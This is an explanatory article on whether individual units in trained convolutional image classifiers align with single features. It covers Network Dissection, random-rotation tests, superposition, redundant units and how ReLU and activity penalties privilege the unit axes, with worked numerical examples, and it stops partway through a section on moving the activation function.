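# Do individual neurons in trained vision networks line up with single features, and why do similar neurons persist?

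## Units, directions and bases in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image in a series of layers. Many are image classifiers, which take in the pixels of a photograph and output a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as dog breeds or vehicle types. Each layer between the pixels and the scores describes the image through the outputs of dozens or hundreds of small pattern detectors. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often examine these detectors one at a time. This makes sense only if a single detector corresponds to a feature, such as a curve or a dog's snout, and researchers have disagreed about whether it does since at least 2013. It is also unclear why trained layers often contain several detectors that respond to nearly the same images.

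Most of the evidence on both questions comes from three image-classifier designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and ResNet. Researchers usually train them on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

### What a convolutional layer computes

The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* derives the convolutional layer from two assumptions about images: a visual pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, and a detector needs to look only at a small neighbourhood to find it. The layer therefore slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. For filter number o at position (i, j), the result is

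H(o, i, j) = u(o) + Σ K(o, c, a, b) · X(c, i + a, j + b)

where X is the input, K holds the weights and u the biases. The sum runs over the input channels c (red, green and blue in the first layer) and over the offsets a and b inside the filter's window. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights and one bias, so a layer with 64 such filters has 1,792 parameters, however large the image.

An activation function then acts on each result separately. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small example without the sliding, with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A detector with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 computes 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another detector, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, computes about −3.02, so its output after ReLU is zero.

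A unit is one output channel of a convolutional layer, meaning a single filter and the map of responses it produces across the image. Many papers call it a neuron, but Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers use "neuron" only for the response of one channel at one position. *Feature Visualization* (2017) follows that narrower usage and calls the whole map a channel.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of numbers. Two dimensions of the cube correspond to position in the image, and the third corresponds to the layer's units. The numbers at a single position, one per unit, form the activation vector at that position. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 units, so its activation vectors each contain 256 numbers. Researchers also take each unit's average or maximum over all positions to get one activation vector for the whole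 image.

### Axes, oblique directions and rotations

An activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In the standard basis of that space, each axis corresponds to one unit. With two units, the axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A direction is a vector of length one, and an oblique direction combines several units with non-zero weights. The projection of an activation vector onto a direction measures how far the vector extends in that direction. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries.

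The activation vector (3, 4) has a projection of 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3 onto the first axis, which is the first unit's activation. Its projection onto the oblique direction (0.6, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This equals the vector's length, so the vector lies entirely along that direction. Its projection onto the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0.

These two oblique directions can serve as a new pair of axes. Switching to them is a rotation, which preserves every length and angle, and it turns (3, 4) into (5, 0). No information is lost, since the reverse rotation recovers (3, 4) exactly.

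A feature is, loosely, a property of the image that the layer represents, such as the presence of fur, but the field has no settled definition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, use the word for any single number that is a function of the input, and claim that the features in trained networks typically correspond to directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, find that definition too broad because it would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". They lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, though they admit that this is slightly circular. They call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

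A feature lies on an axis if its direction is that of a single unit, and between axes if its direction combines several units. For example, a two-unit layer might represent fur along the first axis, (1, 0), and wheels along (0.6, 0.8). Fur of strength 3 then produces the vector (3, 0), and a wheel of strength 5 produces (3, 4). The first unit's value is 3 in both cases, so it isn't enough to distinguish fur from a wheel. Both features can still be recovered from the two units together. The wheel's strength is 1.25 times the second unit's value, and the fur's strength is the first unit's value minus 0.75 times the second's.

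That recovery uses only weighted sums, and a readout built from weighted sums works equally well with any rotated set of axes. Suppose a readout gives the first unit a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. For the activation vector (3, 4), it yields 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Rotating the activation vector to (5, 0) and the weights in the same way to (2, −1) gives the same result, 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10. This holds for every activation vector, because rotating the activations and weights together leaves the sum of their products unchanged.

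*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument to everything that follows a layer. The network can be written as g(f(x)), where f computes the layer's activation vectors from the image x and g does the rest. If Q is a rotation, replacing f(x) with Qf(x) and putting the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, at the front of g leaves the output unchanged for every image. When g begins with another convolution, Qᵀ can be merged into that convolution's weights. Accuracy therefore can't be used to tell whether features lie on the unit axes.

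### What can be special about a unit's axis

Discussions of single units often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that the architecture treats the unit axes differently from other directions, that features tend to align with those axes, and that a person can name what each unit detects.

Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes a privileged basis if the architecture or the training treats them differently from rotated ones. Their example of a representation without one is word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in language models. If you apply any invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, so the individual coordinates have no special meaning. A convolutional layer does have a privileged basis because its activation function acts on each unit separately. *The Spotlight Resonance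 Method* (2025) makes the same point about most common activation functions, including tanh, a smooth function that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

Axis alignment is the degree to which features lie along single units instead of oblique directions. Alignment is complete when every feature has a unit to itself and partial when each feature's direction mixes only a few units. Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis encourages alignment but does not guarantee it. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* likewise warns that training makes the channels jointly useful, so an edge detector may be a direction in channel space rather than a single channel. A stronger form of the alignment claim is that separately trained networks settle on the same axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls this the convergent basis hypothesis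 and contrasts it with an arbitrary basis hypothesis, under which two networks represent the same information with their axes rotated at random.

Whether people can name a unit's feature depends on the observer as well as the network. A unit can represent exactly one feature that no word describes. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water. If most directions in the space matched recognisable concepts, people could name most units, but they could name most random mixtures of units just as well. A list of well-labelled units therefore doesn't show that the unit axes are special unless the units are compared with other directions. Researchers have disagreed about the result of that comparison. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random mixtures looked as meaningful as single units, and Bau and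 colleagues reported the opposite in 2017.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several stimuli that seem unrelated. The standard example is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that the unit responds to these separately, rather than to some subtle likeness between cats and cars, because images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as distinct things. They contrast it with a unit that detects dog heads in any pose, which also responds to varied images but has a single subject. Polysemantic units make a network hard to trace because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

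The word "seem" in the definition matters because a direction that tracks one quantity can look polysemantic. In a comment under the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the direction is polysemantic.

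According to the superposition hypothesis, polysemantic units arise because a layer represents more features than it has units, by giving the features directions that are not all at right angles to each other. For example, a two-unit layer can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the projection onto its own direction is 1 and the projection onto each of the others is −0.5. A ReLU in the next layer removes the two negative values, leaving only the active feature. When two features are active together at strength 1, they partly cancel, and the projection onto each of their directions is only 0.5. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference, and it stays small if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images. A space with n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number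 of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n, so large layers have room for far more features.

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation, from superposition, this explanation of it. The fur-and-wheel layer above has a polysemantic first unit, but it holds two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition. Another example in the essay is a small network that multiplies two numbers x and y. A natural way to do this is to compute (x + y)²/4 and subtract (x − y)²/4. Some units then respond when either number is large, so they look polysemantic even though the problem has just two dimensions. The distinction matters in practice because a rotation can give each feature its own axis when there are no more features than units and the features lie at right angles, but not under superposition. In that case researchers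 use tools such as sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

### Redundant units

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes several units in GoogLeNet that all detect floppy ears. It is not obvious why a trained layer would keep such similar units when each could hold its own feature, especially if the layer has more features than units, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. Training might produce duplicates and not remove them, or the network might perform better with them. The units may also not be duplicates, since they appear to differ slightly in the ear length, droopiness and surroundings they respond to. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues describe are a clearer example of similar units that detect different things. Each responds to the same kind of curve at a different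 orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations.

Redundant units are units in the same layer whose responses carry largely the same information. In the extreme case of exact copies, one unit's incoming weights and bias equal the other's multiplied by a single positive number. Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the responses of exact copies also differ only by that factor.

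Suppose the second of two units always has 4/3 the activation of the first. Every activation vector of the pair is then a multiple of (3, 4), so the two units use only one dimension. The projection onto the oblique direction (0.6, 0.8) contains all their information, and the projection onto the perpendicular direction is always zero.

Ablation means setting a unit's output to zero, or to some other constant, and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. It shows how much the rest of the network, with its present weights, relies on that unit, but not whether the unit carries information found nowhere else. In the scaled pair, the readout with weights 2 and 1 gives 10 on the vector (3, 4), and setting the first unit to zero reduces this to 4. Raising the second unit's weight from 1 to 2.5 then restores the original readout on this image and every other.

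## Do single units match concepts better than rotated mixtures of units?

The conflicting results of 2013 and 2017 come from different measurements, so both can be correct, but they support different claims about the unit axes.

### Top images for units and for random directions

Researchers often try to find out what a unit detects by collecting the images that excite it most and looking for what they share. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this practice assumes the unit axes are especially useful for extracting meaning from a layer. They tested the assumption by running the same search along random directions.

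Szegedy and colleagues searched only held-out images, which the network had not seen in training. For a unit, they picked the images x with the largest values of ⟨φ(x), e⟩, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector, e is the unit's axis and the brackets denote projection. For a random direction v, they picked the images with the largest ⟨φ(x), v⟩.

They ran the comparison on AlexNet and on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On MNIST, the top images for one unit were zeros, fives and sixes with a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction were twos with a loop at the lower left. Some groups of top images needed a two-part description. The images for one unit had either an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and those for one random direction had either an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. On AlexNet, with photographs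 from ImageNet's validation set, the images in each group again seemed to belong together, for both units and random directions.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the unit axes are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units. Their example rows do show that coherent top images alone are not evidence that a unit is special. The stronger claim, that there is no difference, requires a count of how often each kind of direction yields a coherent row. They gave no such count, nor any scores from independent raters. They also acknowledged that the top images reveal little about how the network behaves on all other images.

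### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Bau and colleagues compared each unit's activity against image labels instead of judging it by eye. Their method scores each unit on how well its activity marks the pixels that show a concept, such as a dog.

The labels come from Broden, a dataset Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while most others mark individual pixels. A pixel can carry several labels at once, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as cat, leg and black. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped positional distinctions such as "left", and kept only concepts with at least ten images.

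They then ran every Broden image through the network and recorded each unit's activation at every position. For each unit, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset, so a unit with generally weak responses gets a low threshold. A unit's response map is much coarser than the image, so they enlarged it by interpolation to the size of the label mask. The unit's active region is the set of pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.

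The score for unit k and concept c is the intersection over union, or IoU, of the active region and the labelled region:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|

Here M(k, x) is the unit's active region in image x, L(c, x) is the region labelled with the concept, and the vertical bars count pixels. Both sums run over all images that have at least one label from the concept's category. The IoU is 1 if the two regions coincide in every image and 0 if they never overlap.

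Suppose there are only two images. In one, the unit is active on 600 pixels, a dog covers 1,000, and 300 pixels belong to both, so the union contains 600 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,300 pixels. In the other, the unit is active on 200 pixels, a dog covers 500, and the two regions don't overlap, so the union contains 700. The IoU is (300 + 0) / (1,300 + 700) = 0.15.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest IoU. The unit in the example is therefore a dog detector unless another concept has an IoU above 0.15. They summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of concepts that at least one unit detects, so five dog detectors add only one to the count.

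The activation threshold limits how high a score can go, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 10% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/10 = 0.05, even if the whole active region falls inside the concept. At that activation level and cut-off, no unit can be a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels or less than 0.02%. The number of detectors depends on the cut-off, but Bau and colleagues found that changing it didn't affect the ranking of networks.

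Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. In conv5, the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written description that other raters confirmed. For these units, raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the Network Dissection labels. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%. The Network Dissection labels did worse there because Broden has too few words for simple colours and textures.

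ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG (another image classifier), GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes also had more than networks trained on ImageNet's objects. These counts depend partly on the number of units. When Bau and colleagues widened conv5 in a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, many more unique detectors appeared, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units brought no significant further gain. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues divided the counts by the number of units in an extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), VGG ranked first.

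A detector count alone doesn't measure axis alignment. A network with few detectors may not represent Broden's concepts, or it may represent them along directions that don't line up with single units. Rotating the axes of a single layer distinguishes these possibilities because it changes the directions being tested but preserves the layer's information.

### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues designed their rotation test to decide between two hypotheses. The first is that concepts lie along most directions in the space, so any direction could reveal one and units are not special. The second is that directions matching a concept are unusual, and units match concepts because training converges to a special basis. If the first hypothesis is true, a random rotation should change which concepts have detectors but not how many do, whereas if the second is true, the number should fall.

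Bau and colleagues applied the test to conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, which has 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories such as kitchen and coast. They filled a 256 × 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then used the Gram–Schmidt procedure to make its columns perpendicular to each other. The result is a matrix Q drawn uniformly from all rotations of the 256-dimensional space. Each coordinate of a rotated activation vector is the projection of the original vector onto one random oblique direction. They scored the 256 rotated coordinates the same way as the original units.

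The directions in the rotated layer detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes gradually, using fractional powers of Q. In two dimensions, if Q rotates by 60 degrees, then Q to the power 0.5 rotates by 30 degrees. In 256 dimensions, a rotation turns up to 128 separate planes, each by its own angle, and raising it to the power α multiplies every angle by α. As α rose from 0 to 1, the number of unique detectors declined. Because the loss grew with the distance from the unit axes, it is unlikely that one unlucky choice of Q caused it.

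Later experiments on standard networks gave the same result. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on one AlexNet trained on Places365, a related scene collection, and on another trained on ImageNet. The count fell in both networks, and fell further in the scene network, which started with more detectors. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, rotated a layer of ResNet-50, a much deeper network, and the share of units that matched a concept fell there too. It did not fall at layers whose output has no activation function.

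Another result from Bau and colleagues suggests that training conditions affect alignment. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values during training. When they added it to every convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly. Their tentative explanation is that the rescaling makes it easy for the network's axes to rotate during training. However, batch normalisation doesn't remove alignment altogether, since ResNet-50 also uses it and still loses detectors under rotation.

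The rotation test rules out hypothesis 1 for these layers, at least for concepts that Broden contains. Its support for hypothesis 2 is weaker because the two hypotheses leave out an intermediate case. Suppose each feature's direction mixes four units equally, so that each unit's axis has a projection of 0.5 onto it. A random direction in 256 dimensions typically has a projection of only about 0.06, and even the best of 256 rotated directions usually reaches a little under 0.2. The units would therefore match concepts far better than the rotated directions, even though no feature lay on an axis. An 80% drop shows that features are closer to the unit axes than to random ones, but they may be only partly aligned.

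### Coherent top images and agreement over a dataset

The two studies' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. *Feature Visualization* describes an experience consistent with both sets of results, in which random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than unit directions do. The random directions pictured in the article are hand-picked, so they show that such directions can seem interpretable, but not how often they do.

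A direction can have coherent top images and still match its concept badly. Suppose one unit responds only to cats and another only to cars, each with a strength between 0 and 5. The projection onto the oblique direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times the strength for a cat and 0.8 times the strength for a car, so the strongest cats reach 3 and the strongest cars reach 4. The top images are therefore all cars, and someone who looked only at those would call the direction a car detector. But with a threshold of 2.4, the active region includes cats stronger than 4 as well as cars stronger than 3. Including the cats enlarges the union but not the intersection, which lowers the IoU for cars.

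Network Dissection takes in far more of a unit's highest activations than a row of top images does. Conv5 of AlexNet has 13 × 13 positions per image and Broden has roughly 60,000 images, so the top 0.5% amounts to about 50,000 positions. Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated direction. For most concepts, the single unit did better on both the top images and the IoU. The two measures disagreed for heads, where the top images of a rotated direction looked highly consistent but its IoU over the whole dataset showed a poorer match.

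Coherence is still worth measuring because it requires no list of concepts, and later researchers have replaced Szegedy and colleagues' informal judgement with scores. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used another trained network to measure the average similarity between a direction's top five images. They checked this kind of automatic judgement against people's choices in an earlier experiment on ResNet-50. Agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was weaker in deeper layers.

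In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) collected 16,835 responses from 481 participants. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activate a direction and nine contrasting ones, and the participant chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Earlier researchers had used much the same task, but Colin and colleagues identified a semantic confound in it. What the images depict can help people choose correctly even if they haven't recognised the pattern that excites the direction. Colin and colleagues added a control to reduce this effect. Szegedy and colleagues had no such control when they judged whether a row of images looked related.

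Different measures may also rank the same directions differently. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several standard measures on features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from image models. The measures didn't correlate with one another or with a score for how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from a verbal description. The image models were transformers rather than convolutional networks, so the result doesn't explain the disagreement over AlexNet. But it does make it risky to treat coherent top images or agreement with labels as a general measure of whether a direction is meaningful.

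### What a fixed list of concepts can miss

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it detects something people would understand but Broden doesn't contain. Network Dissection's label can also be close to the human description without matching it. It labelled one unit in the fourth layer of the scene-trained AlexNet "crosswalk", where human raters wrote "horizontal lines". It labelled another with the texture "chequered", where the raters wrote "windows".

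The test uses the same list of concepts before and after rotation, so concepts missing from the list don't automatically favour single units. They could if features with everyday names tend to lie near single units while unnamed features tend to lie along oblique directions, because the test would then count the aligned features and miss the rest. The detector counts don't show whether this is true, so the 80% drop applies only to features that match Broden's labels.

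The test can also count polysemantic units as detectors, because a unit only has to overlap enough with one concept and can respond to others too. Suppose a unit's active region covers 1,000 pixels, half of them on cats and half on cars, in a dataset where cats cover 1,500 pixels. Its IoU for cats is 500 / (1,000 + 1,500 − 500) = 0.25, well above the cut-off, so it counts as a cat detector. Zhou and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

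Several rotated directions that respond to the same prominent concept count as one unique detector, so rotation can reduce the number of unique detectors more than the number of directions that match a concept. This matters for hypothesis 1, which concerns how many directions are interpretable, not how many different concepts they cover.

### Random directions and well-chosen ones

A random rotation is a weak comparison for the unit axes because ReLU outputs are never negative. Each direction in the rotation gives substantial weight to almost all 256 units, and about half of those weights are negative, so no image can produce an activation vector that points along it. Every rotation includes directions with negative weights unless it only reorders the units. Two directions without negative weights can be at right angles only if they share no units, so 256 such directions in a 256-unit layer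 must each consist of a single unit. Part of the drop in detectors could therefore come from how ReLU shapes the activations rather than from where training placed the features. A rotation test on an untrained network would help separate these explanations, but Bau and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Godfrey and colleagues reported the test only for trained networks.

A more demanding test compares the units with a deliberately chosen rotation. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched, without using concept labels, for a rotation under which each image position strongly activates only a few of the new directions. They scored the resulting directions on Broden with two measures that avoid a fixed IoU cut-off. The first is equivalent to adding up every direction's IoU with its assigned concept,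 and the second adds up only the best IoU for each concept. For example, two dog directions scoring 0.2 and 0.1 and a sky direction scoring 0.3 give totals of 0.6 and 0.5.

In the last convolutional layers of ResNet18, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the chosen rotation scored higher than the unit axes on both measures. In VGG16 it scored higher on the sum over all directions but about the same on the sum over different concepts, so the gain came largely from additional directions for concepts the units already covered. But when Doumanoglou and colleagues removed the search's penalty on directions that almost never activate, the rotation's sum over all directions fell well below that of the units in both networks they tried, ResNet18 and VGG16.

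Doumanoglou and colleagues learned the activation thresholds for their new directions during the search but gave the units the standard 0.5% threshold, so some of the new directions' advantage may come from better thresholds rather than better directions. The search also started from the unit axes, so the improved directions may not be far from them. Still, the result contradicts the strongest reading of hypothesis 2, that the unit axes are the best available basis for concepts. Klindt and colleagues and Colin and colleagues also found an advantage for learned mixtures of units, whose top images were more coherent than those of single units.

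## Why the activation function singles out the unit axes

Randomly rotating a layer's axes reduces the number of concepts they match, so something must distinguish the unit axes from other directions. The activation function is the obvious candidate, because weighted sums work equally well on any rotated axes.

### Which linear maps pass through ReLU

ReLU and rotation don't commute, meaning that the result depends on which is applied first. Take the vector (1, −1) and a 45-degree anticlockwise rotation. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation takes to about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

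Later weights cannot correct this mismatch. ReLU changes both (1, −1) and (1, −2) to (1, 0), so later layers cannot distinguish them. If the rotation comes first, the two vectors end up as (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0), which are different. The rotations in the rotation test did not cause this problem because they came after the activation function, where the next layer's weights can undo them. A rotation before ReLU changes which numbers are negative, and therefore which information ReLU discards.

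Godfrey and colleagues worked out which invertible linear maps pass through an activation function. A matrix A passes through ReLU if there is a matrix B such that ReLU(Ax) = B·ReLU(x) for every vector x. Three choices of x are enough to find all such matrices. The vector e(j) has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere.

- With x = e(j), ReLU leaves x unchanged, so column j of B equals column j of A with any negative entries replaced by zero.
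- With x = −e(j), ReLU gives zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is zero only if column j of A has no negative entries. This holds for every column, so B = A.
- With x = e(j) − e(k), ReLU gives e(j), so the right-hand side is column j of A. In row i, the left-hand side is the larger of 0 and A(i, j) − A(i, k). This equals A(i, j) only if one of the two entries is zero, so no row of A has two non-zero entries.

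An invertible matrix has no rows of zeros, and two of its rows can't have their only non-zero entries in the same column. The matrix A therefore has exactly one positive entry in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. Any such map gives the same result whether it is applied before or after ReLU. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (y, 2x) changes (3, −1) to (−1, 6), and ReLU then gives (0, 6). Applying ReLU first gives (3, 0), which the map also takes to (0, 6).

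Godfrey and colleagues' own proof compares the slopes of the two sides and covers almost every activation function that isn't a straight line. The S-shaped sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, are more restrictive than ReLU and allow only reorderings. A layer without an activation function allows every invertible map, including all rotations.

These rules identify the unit axes without using any data. Doubling the second unit turns the direction (1, 1) into (1, 2), tripling it gives (1, 3), and so on without end. But reordering the units only swaps the axes, and positive rescaling leaves each axis in place. Godfrey and colleagues prove that any finite set of directions that all these maps preserve must lie along the unit axes.

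They also tested the rule on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a matrix, which changed the inputs to the ReLU. Then they froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 passes through the data. The network's starting accuracy was about 87%. Over ten runs, random rotations lowered it significantly more than random reorderings and rescalings did.

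### Why a privileged basis is not enough

The derivation shows that the unit axes differ from other directions, but not that features will align with them. A ReLU's output vector can point in any direction that has no negative entries. The wheel feature in the earlier two-unit example had the direction (0.6, 0.8), which passes through ReLU unchanged. A network can produce that direction by giving both units positive weights for wheels.

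Godfrey and colleagues present their result as a possible justification for studying single units, but note that it omits the effects of the training procedure. Something else has to penalize oblique directions more than the axes, or make them harder to learn. One candidate is a penalty on activity.

### Non-negative units and the cost of activity

Suppose two independent features are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and two units must encode them with nonnegative values. The penalty on a code is its mean squared activity, which is the sum of the squared unit values, averaged over all images. In the aligned code, each unit equals one feature. The square of each feature averages 1/3, so the total penalty is 2/3, or about 0.67.

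If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, one unit holds the sum of the features divided by √2, which ranges from 0 to 1.41. The other holds their difference divided by √2, which ranges from −0.71 to 0.71, so it needs a constant of 0.71 added to stay non-negative. Each unit then has a mean of 0.71 and a variance of 1/12, which gives a mean square of 0.5 + 0.083, or about 1.17 for the two units together. The total variance is the same in both codes, so the increase of 0.5 over the unrotated code comes entirely from the units' higher average activity.

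Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved a general version of this result. They consider independent features with mean zero and variance σ², each ranging from −a to a, and units that hold weighted sums of the features plus a constant. If every unit uses the smallest constant that keeps it non-negative, the cost is

(1 + a²/σ²) · C + a² · Σ |M(j, k)| · |M(j, l)|

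where C is the total variance of the units and M(j, k) is the weight of feature k in unit j. The sum runs over all units j and all ordered pairs of different features k and l. In the example, after centring the features, a is 1/2, σ² is 1/12 and C is 1/6, so the first term is 0.67 for both codes. The second term is zero for the aligned code and 0.5 for the rotated one. For a fixed total variance, the cheapest codes are those in which no unit mixes features.

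A unit that mixes independent features needs a larger constant because the features sometimes reach their least favourable values together. A unit that holds 0.8 times one feature minus 0.6 times another can fall as low as −1.4a, and its constant has to cover that case, however rare it is. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) shows that separation therefore depends on the range of combinations that occur, not on statistical independence. Correlated features still get separate units if every combination of their extreme values occurs. But if a strong snout never appeared without fur, a unit that mixed the two would need a smaller constant, and there would be less reason to separate them.

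The penalties on activity and weights can favour alignment without discouraging redundant units. Whittington and colleagues point out that four copies of a unit, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weight, make the same prediction as the original with the same total activity and weight penalties.

In simulations, Whittington and colleagues mixed six independent features with a random rotation and trained a network with one hidden layer to predict a set of targets from the mixtures. Units became selective for single features only when training combined all three of non-negativity, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. A penalty that encouraged sparse activity did not align units with single features. In networks with five hidden layers, all layers aligned when the inputs were linear mixtures of the features, but only the later layers aligned when those inputs were cubed.

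Their experiment closest to an image classifier used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The images showed simple three-dimensional scenes that varied in six ways. Adding a ReLU to the compressed layer improved a standard measure of how well the network gave each kind of variation its own unit.

It is uncertain whether the theory explains alignment in ordinary classifiers, for two reasons. First, classifier training usually penalises large weights but not large activations, and in the simulations alignment failed without the penalty on large activations.

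The second is that the proof covers only codes that are linear in the features, a condition that Whittington and colleagues added in a later correction. Their counterexample has two features spread evenly between −1 and 1, and four units. Each 45-degree mixture of the features gets two units, one for its positive values and one for the size of its negative values, and neither unit needs a constant. Every unit depends on both features, yet the code's mean squared activity, summed over the units, is 0.67, half that of the best linear code with the same total of squared readout weights. Splitting the unmixed features in the same way gives the same total, since a rotation preserves the sum of squares. The aligned code therefore has no advantage in mean squared activity in this example, and a ReLU layer is well suited to computing either code.

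Neuroscientists still use this argument. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) cites non-negative firing rates and the energy that firing requires as reasons why many brain cells respond to a single variable. It adds that biological neurons differ in type, which affects which cells represent which variable. The units of a ReLU layer have no such differences, so a penalty on activity could favour alignment but could not determine which unit represents which feature.

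### Removing the activation function

Experiments that change the activation function provide more direct evidence. If the activation function causes alignment, removing it should make the unit axes no better than rotated ones. Godfrey and colleagues tested this in ResNet-50, whose blocks each add their result to their own input and normally apply a ReLU to the sum. They trained a version without that ReLU on ImageNet for 88 passes through the data, and it reached 76.1% accuracy. They then rotated a block's output by increasing amounts and counted matching concepts with Network Dissection.

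In the modified network, the share of axes that matched a concept stayed constant as the rotation grew, whereas it falls in the ordinary ResNet-50. Godfrey and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network designed without an activation function after the addition in each block. The share rose with rotation in ConvNeXt and at a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50. The symmetry argument predicts no drop where there is no activation function, but it doesn't explain a rise.

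This is the strongest evidence that ReLU contributes to alignment in a realistic image classifier, because the two versions of ResNet-50 have nearly the same architecture. But the comparison has weaknesses. Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves and took the ordinary one pretrained from a public library, so the training procedures may also differ. The networks without the final activation function already had far fewer matching units, which left less room for a drop. And a constant share of matches can mean either that the features have no preferred directions or that they favour other axes that the test didn't examine.

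### Moving the activation function

George Bird, who introduced *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, moved the activation function to different axes instead of removing it. Ordinary tanh acts on each unit's value. Bird's version projects the activation vector onto a chosen set of directions, applies tanh to each projection, multiplies each direction by its result, and adds them up. For example, with the axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the vector (3, 4) has projections 5 and 0. Tanh changes 5 to almost exactly 1, so the output is about (0.6, 0.8), whereas ordinary tanh would give about (1, 1). The moved function is just as non-linear, but its special directions no longer line up with the unit axes.

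After the move, features should follow the activation function if it causes them to gather on the unit axes, and should stay on those axes if the cause is unrelated to it.

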